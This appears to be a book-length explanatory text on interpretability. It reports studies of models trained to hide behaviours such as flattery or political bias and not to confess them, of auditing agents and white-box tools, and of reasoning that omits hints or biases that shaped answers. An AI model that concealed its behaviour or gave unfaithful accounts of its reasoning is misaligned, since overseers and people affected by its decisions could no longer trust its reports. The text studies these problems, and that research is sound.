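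Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

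| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a second model generated many varied prompts for the agent. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat. These techniques don't require the weights, but they require more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window provides.

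White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. The average success rate was 46.9% with five such tools and 40.2% with chat alone. With models that had received the stricter training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One reason was that models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

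Some tools helped with particular models. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features related to AI governance. It found it in 15 when it chose the first words of the model's reply, with help from the second model. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

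### Reading a hidden rule

In a narrower task, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule that used one to four of ten fields, such as a car's colour and price. Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, some learned to give false explanations based on other fields, and some got no training in explaining. An AI investigator saw ten examples of a model's answers, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to new cases.

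| Information besides the ten examples | Models with no explanation | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
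| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

If a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as looking inside. Otherwise, gradient-based methods gave a small but consistent advantage. For relevance patching, this advantage grew to about 10 percentage points when the investigator had only three examples. The other white-box tools made little difference.

The reason, much as with probes, is that autoencoder features and a method that reads words from the middle layers mostly showed which fields the model had registered, while gradients showed which fields its answer depended on. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3% for the other two methods. But when rules used four fields, even the best method predicted only 61% of the answers, in a task where guessing gets about half right.

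### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to read from activations. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour that arose naturally in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although the result could be higher than "max". When the researchers' program renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

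They collected many such experiments, gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials the predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in plain English. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it was still true after the team had an AI agent spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

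The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The output of one of the plain-English tools included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. When a model has a planted secret, an investigator can look for an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention. In the coding example, however, the cause was in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

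Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one of the plain-English tools had suggested a cause for some behaviour. In all four, a language model could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

The researchers did not test circuits, and they excluded activation patching and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. They chose questions that anyone could answer by editing the prompt, because they needed a way to mark the answers. Developers also use white-box tools on harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a safety test without mentioning it. No simple edit to the prompt can settle that, so it is hard to tell when the tool is wrong. Karvonen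 and colleagues therefore treat their result as a warning about these harder cases.

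## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

Unlike a credit score, a language model can write out reasons for its answers. Suppose a lender asks a model whether to approve an application. The model answers "refuse" and, when asked why, writes that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The lender can read this explanation without using gradients or sparse autoencoders.

When a language model refuses a loan application and is asked why, it produces the explanation by the same process as the decision. A program runs the network on the application, the decision and the question, adds a token to the text, and runs the network again. Attention heads can use the activations that led to "refuse", so the explanation could depend on them, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it does. A sentence about debts is a likely continuation after a refusal, whatever caused it, and a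 loan officer who had seen only the application and the word "refuse" could have written the same sentence.

An explanation is plausible if it is the kind of reason a competent person might give. A reader can judge plausibility from the text alone, but needs evidence about the model to judge whether the explanation is also faithful.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which a model's explanation of its answer differs from how it computed the answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and used attribution graphs to trace how it reached 95. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

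When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a valid way to add, but it doesn't match what the tracing found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such text to imitate. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so other processes may also have contributed to the answer.

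Here the model gave its answer first and explained it afterwards. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning seems more likely to be faithful, because the answer can depend on the text before it.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning without looking inside the model. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models followed this pattern in their own answers but generally gave other reasons for them.

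In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test on two models trained to reason at length. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and measured how often the models mentioned a hint that had influenced their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out for brevity.

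Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with hints pointing to a particular wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hints more often.

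| What the hint claimed about the wrong answer | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the tests. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

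Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. A sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, and 186 of 5,976 answers switched to it. If chance produced that many switches for every kind of hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches behind the 35.5% in the first row, and in those cases the model would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

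The difference between the reasoning and the final answer is much larger. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the final answer therefore usually won't learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. An account can leave out one influence and still describe the other steps correctly. But an account that leaves out the influence of an applicant's religion is little help to her, even if the rest is correct.

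### Loan decisions without planted hints

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) looked for such influences in simulated decisions about loans, job candidates and university applicants. A program suggests attributes that might matter, writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and compares the model's decisions. It then checks whether the model's reasoning cites that attribute as a justification.

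In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. One pair is weak evidence, because a model may decide a borderline case differently on a second run. But over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 decisions. When the decision changed, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

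Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and rarely gave the formal style as a reason. Across the three tasks, every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that the direction of these effects may partly reflect other features of the test applications.

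Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 types of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted hints, although models trained to reason at length did better. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposite questions, with a different argument each time.

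### When the written steps do the work

The strongest reason to trust written reasoning is that some tasks can't be done without it. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. The chain of ten XOR networks turns 0.31 into 0.62, then 0.76, then 0.48, and so on. A language model with too few layers to compute all ten values at once can write each one down and use it in the next step. If someone changes the written 0.76 to 0.70, the next value becomes 0.60 instead of 0.48. If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered 95, carrying might really have been its method.

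How much the written steps matter depends on the task. Young describes an earlier study in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. They found that the effect on the answers varied considerably. Using its tracing method, Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the step it had written down, the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

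Reasoning can also affect an answer without appearing in the model's later explanation. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into models' reasoning, such as an intention to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The answers changed accordingly, but the models seldom disclosed the reason when asked. When the inserted thoughts were extreme, the disclosure rate was 17.9% for Qwen3-235B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning written before the answer is therefore better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards.

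Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs written reasoning to do a task, that reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer. A yes-or-no decision on a short loan application may not require any written reasoning. The model may reach a refusal as it reads the application, and then write reasoning that leads to that refusal.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

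Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test self-explanations by their usefulness. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers in similar cases. The researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure of success is

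gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is the share of errors it removed, 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%.

A model's explanations could help even if it knew nothing special about itself, since any sensible explanation might. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 family. In all five families, the gain was larger with the models' own explanations, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the unrelated models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not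 depend on such knowledge.

Explanations can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not intervening. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. On the income-prediction task, however, changes in sex, race or age were no more likely than other changes to produce such failures.

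### Can a model report its internal states?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests self-knowledge more directly. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. The state must affect the report without going through text the model has already written, because anyone could read that text. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it.

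Lindsey recorded the activation pattern that text in capital letters produces, added it to Claude Opus 4.1's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model reported one that seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best choice of layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and that other details in the models' reports may be invented.

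Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether even the successes show introspection. A model could succeed in Lindsey's experiment by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that its activations had been altered. The three researchers added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with downloadable weights often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained how the two differ. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to the claim that models introspect. It changed activations while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the changes caused the models' reports about them.

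Anthropic's work with the J-lens, which reads single words from a model's middle layers, suggests that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that the J-lens can express as words and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variation. But when they swapped the first part for that of another concept, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

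*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that a model's report can differ from the behaviour it describes. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of its internal activity that the J-lens reads. Claude then said the language was French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. People make similar mistakes. In experiments by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), they confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

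### An official who asks for reasons

Suppose a model advises an official to refuse someone a benefit, and she then asks it to write a letter giving the reasons, which the law may require. The letter may be clear and accurate about the facts in the file, but that doesn't show why the model recommended refusal. To find out, the official has to change the file and run the model again. If the letter gives undeclared income as the reason, she can remove that income and see whether the recommendation changes. She can also test whether it changes when she alters only the applicant's name or religion. She needs several runs of each version, because the answer may vary by chance. She should also keep any written reasoning the model produces, since it may mention an influence that the letter omits.

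If the official made the decision herself, the model has no access to her reasons unless she provides them. Otherwise, it will write reasons that someone might have had for refusing this application. She can correct the draft if she knows why she refused it, but if she was unsure, she may adopt a reason because it sounds convincing.

The official can also treat the draft as an argument and check whether its facts are right and whether they alone would justify a refusal. It would help to ask the model for a letter approving the same application. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same debt-to-income ratio to justify both a refusal and an approval, which an official who had read only the refusal would not have known.

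## Should decisions about people be left to models simple enough to read?

An official who uses a short points table to refuse a benefit can be sure that the stated reasons match the calculation, because the table shows every step. Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models for high-stakes decisions, instead of using opaque models and explaining them afterwards.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can be unreliable or incomplete. If an explanation agrees with an opaque model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person who receives it can't tell whether their case is one of those. Anyone looking for mistakes has to check both the original model and the one that explains it. Other explanations are correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse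 flute", and they highlight almost the same areas.

Opaque models are also hard to combine with facts that aren't in the database. COMPAS, a proprietary score for predicting rearrest, doesn't consider how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know the score leaves it out. They would see the omission if they could read the model.

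These objections would carry less weight if readable models made many more mistakes, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly when the data form a table whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age or number of missed payments. People often assume that they do conflict. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA published a chart showing models becoming less accurate as they became easier to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data.

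### Three rules and 130 questions

Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules that does the same job as COMPAS:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
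4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

A 23-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the list predicts a new arrest. If he were 24, or had only one prior offence, no rule would apply and the prediction would change. His lawyer can work this out in a few seconds, and each statement is exactly true of the model.

A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) chose the rules. It looks for the list that minimises

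share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, which is about 31 people in the main experiment. With about 122 conditions to choose from, there are roughly 25 billion ways to fill a list of five rules. The search is intractable in the worst case, but CORELS can skip most of it. When it can show that no continuation of a partly built list will beat the best list found so far, it discards that list and all its continuations. Rudin reports that it solved this problem in under a minute. The result comes with a proof that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower sum of training error and rule penalty.

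Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared rule lists with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They split the records into ten parts and tested a list on each part after building it from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. COMPAS has 130 or more questions, so if 1% of the answers contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one.

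COMPAS is an easy benchmark to match, though. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time, and both methods were right about two-thirds of the time. The comparison also reduced COMPAS's ten-point scale to a yes or no, which discards any information in the finer scores. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching its accuracy doesn't show that a rule list can match the best machine learning models. Stronger evidence for that comes from random forests, which were about as accurate as the rule lists on the same data.

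### Why a simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman also thought that accurate models usually had to be complicated. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

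Suppose a complicated model puts the risk of default at 10.3% for borrowers aged 30, 9.6% at 31 and 10.2% at 32. With a few hundred borrowers of each age, nobody can tell these figures apart from a flat 10%, so a model that uses 10% for all three ages is about as accurate. If every curve close to a complicated one fits the data almost as well, one of those curves is likely to be simpler. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves theorems to this effect under certain assumptions, mainly that simple functions can come close enough to the complicated ones.

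The argument works best when outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records can behave differently. A complicated model then tends to fit accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases. Developers therefore have to move towards simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb for checking a particular dataset. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all reach similar accuracy, a simpler model can probably match them.

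Having many good models is less reassuring for the 23-year-old defendant, because their predictions about him differ. In seven of the ten rounds of the Florida experiment, the rule for people with two or three prior offences covered only ages 21 and 22. In the other three, an additional rule covered ages 23 to 25. Seven lists therefore predict that he won't reoffend and three predict that he will, depending on which tenth of the records the researchers left out. Rudin sees such variety as an opportunity for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them, but accuracy gives them little help in deciding his case.

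### The asthma rule

People can also find mistakes in a readable model that accuracy figures don't show. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

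The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule it learned was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent such patients home without that care.

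Testing the networks on more of the same records could not have revealed the danger, because predicting a low risk for patients with asthma was correct in those records. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but which they could correct by changing one weight.

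An auditor might soon have found this particular error even in a network. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later analysed has only 46 entries per patient, so she could change each one in turn and rerun the network. She would probably notice that adding asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patterns that involve several entries at once are much harder to find this way.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model has a graph for each entry and ten more for pairs of entries. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The earlier neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model closed most of the gap. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor can see this on the asthma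 graph and flatten or redraw it.

The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain, probably because they get help sooner. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-learning program of the 1990s had not found this pattern, so nobody knew to look for it in the networks. A readable model shows only what it has learned, and another model trained on the same data may have learned more.

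### Pixels and words

Rudin's argument for simple models is much weaker for images, speech and text. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is dark, predict a sparrow" would fail if the bird moved slightly. These problems also have little of the noise that makes simple models competitive, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin acknowledges that extremely complex networks dominate computer vision and language.

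For images, she proposes making part of the network readable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The similarity scores are part of the calculation, so the explanation isn't added afterward, and such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But ordinary, opaque layers still determine how similar two heads are, so a user can see which heads the network matched but not what made them alike.

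Many decisions about people now depend on images or text, such as X-rays, letters and CVs. For these decisions, the only alternative to an opaque model may be no model, which makes it more important to check what the model responds to. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that used the word "portable", which appeared in some of the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine.

### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

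For tables of data, recent benchmarks are more precise than the DARPA chart. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. One of the models was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The paper ranked the models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means about ten expected wins for every loss. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ranking as it stood in June 2026.

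| Model | Elo, 2025 | How much lower the best model's error was, on average, 2025 | Elo, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | – | – | 1673 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% | 1513 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% | 1433 |
| EBM (additive model) | 1292 | 14.4% | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% | 962 |

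Boosted trees are long sequences of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Based on the 2025 Elo ratings, LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, should beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. However, Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins rather than by how much, and the margins were often small. If LightGBM had an AUC of 0.86 on a task and the average differences in error applied, the additive model would have an AUC of about 0.85.

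The gap has since widened for the best models. TabPFN-3 is a pretrained transformer that can make predictions from a new table of examples without further training. Its rating implies that it would beat the additive model about ten times out of eleven. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a similar trend on another benchmark, which has 189 classification tasks. The newest models of this type won about 83% of comparisons there.

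*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of published comparisons, is more favourable to additive models. It found that neither they nor neural networks consistently performed better on the most common measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more variables, although this advantage had narrowed over time.

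Rudin says that complex networks haven't made much progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The benchmarks suggest this is too strong for tables in general, but they don't settle the matter for credit or bail. TabArena's average combines credit default with tasks such as predicting the strength of concrete, where the outcome depends much more closely on the inputs. On one credit dataset, released by the scoring company FICO for a 2018 competition, Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable and black-box models. TabArena also didn't include optimised rule lists or points tables. An additive model with dozens of graphs is readable, but it takes far longer to read than three rules.

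Benchmarks also don't measure a possible advantage of readable models, because they test every model on a fixed dataset. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But the power company's engineers could understand the simple models and point out errors in the data, and correcting these errors improved the predictions by much more.

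Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The effect of this rule would depend heavily on what counts as "equally". The benchmarks show that if a difference of 0.01 in AUC were enough to justify a black box, the rule would have little effect on many tasks. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A court or hospital could then decide whether the extra accuracy justifies using the black box.

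### Do people understand the models called readable?

Some organisations already choose a less accurate model because they can read it. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, an IBM researcher offered a large insurance company a neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the set of rules because its staff "could relate to [it] more", though relating to a model doesn't necessarily mean using it well.

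Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, registering their hypotheses in advance. In the first experiment, 1,250 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments. One group had no help, and the other four saw predictions from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw it either with its weights or as a black box. The researchers picked apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference between these four groups came from how the model was presented.

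For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature black box's. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were.

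The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the unusual combination, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who saw a black box. The result was the same when another 750 people did the experiment with prices closer to the American average.

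The researchers think the extra numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself, which fits the results of the two later experiments. When participants had to estimate every price before they saw the model, those who saw the weights became better at correcting its mistakes. When the screen pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw all eight weights also did worst overall on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments.

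These participants were not professionals, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. A judge who uses the same three rules every day may learn where they fail. The results still cast doubt on Rudin's expectation that judges would notice what a readable model leaves out. The participants could see the number of bedrooms and the weight on bathrooms, and many still didn't adjust enough for the mismatch. A court that adopts a rule list could therefore ask judges for their own view first and flag unusual cases.

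### Fair variables and fair targets

Understanding a rule perfectly doesn't make it fair. The three-rule list predicts a new arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Anyone who reads the list can easily see this difference and argue about whether a court should ever treat the two differently. That argument is partly about what authorities owe the people they judge, which can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

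The list doesn't mention race, and when Angelino and colleagues let the program use race as a condition, none of the best lists did. Yet both the lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Reading the rules alone can't reveal this difference; finding it takes a black-box test that compares the model's errors across groups. The researchers suggest the difference may arise because the Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

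Angelino and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their lists are fair. They claim only that a transparent model makes fairness easier to debate. They also warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists don't describe causes or weigh the harm of detaining someone who wouldn't reoffend against the harm of releasing someone who would.

The outcome a model is trained to predict can also be a problem. The Florida data record whether someone was charged with a new crime, which depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop as well as on what people do. The pneumonia data had a similar flaw, because they recorded who died after treatment, while the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. Doctors spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. But a rule that predicts new charges from old ones looks like common sense, so a judge could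 read it without suspecting a flaw in the data.

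## Why is a person owed reasons and not just a formula?

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its model scored her 580 and she needed 600. When she asks why, the bank could give three true answers.

It could send her all the model's weights, or a table of feature attributions, which divides the difference between her score and the average of 640 among her entries: +10 for income, −45 for a missed payment and −25 for moving home three times in five years. Or it could write her a letter: "You missed a payment in March and have moved three times in five years. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 610. People who miss a payment usually have little money to spare, so they are more likely to miss another. In our records, people who moved often also defaulted more often."

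If someone else missed that payment, the table and the letter both show her which entry to correct. The weights don't, because they are the same for every applicant. With a copy of her file and a programmer's help, she could use the weights to rerun the model, but few applicants would manage that.

The table may mislead her about how much a clean record would help. Adding back the 45 points gives 625, but the model would give her 610. Attributions don't reliably predict the effect of a change. The letter has the right figure because someone at the bank changed the entry and ran the model again.

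If she thinks the rule is unfair, only the letter gives her a reason she can dispute. She could reply that she missed the payment because she was in hospital, not because she was short of money. The weights and the table show which factors the model uses, but not why the bank thinks it should use them.

### What a refused applicant has to be able to do

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) calls the ability to do such things "informed self-advocacy". It includes agency (adjusting one's conduct to the rules), accountability (getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected) and representation (having a say in what the rules are). Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this, because the officials who arrest and execute him never tell him the charge or the rules of the court.

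Vredenburgh takes her test for a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A limit on what decision-makers may do counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. She applies the test to institutions that people can't easily avoid and in which some people have authority over others. These include courts and welfare offices, and also private bodies that control something people can hardly do without, such as credit.

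One alternative to explaining decisions is to give people evidence of unfair treatment. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. The employers all used personality tests, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. Nobody had explained the rejections, so evidence seems to have been enough for a complaint. But the father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have filed one. Someone who loses a job offer because of her credit score probably doesn't know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To contest the decision, she needs the employer's reason for using the score.

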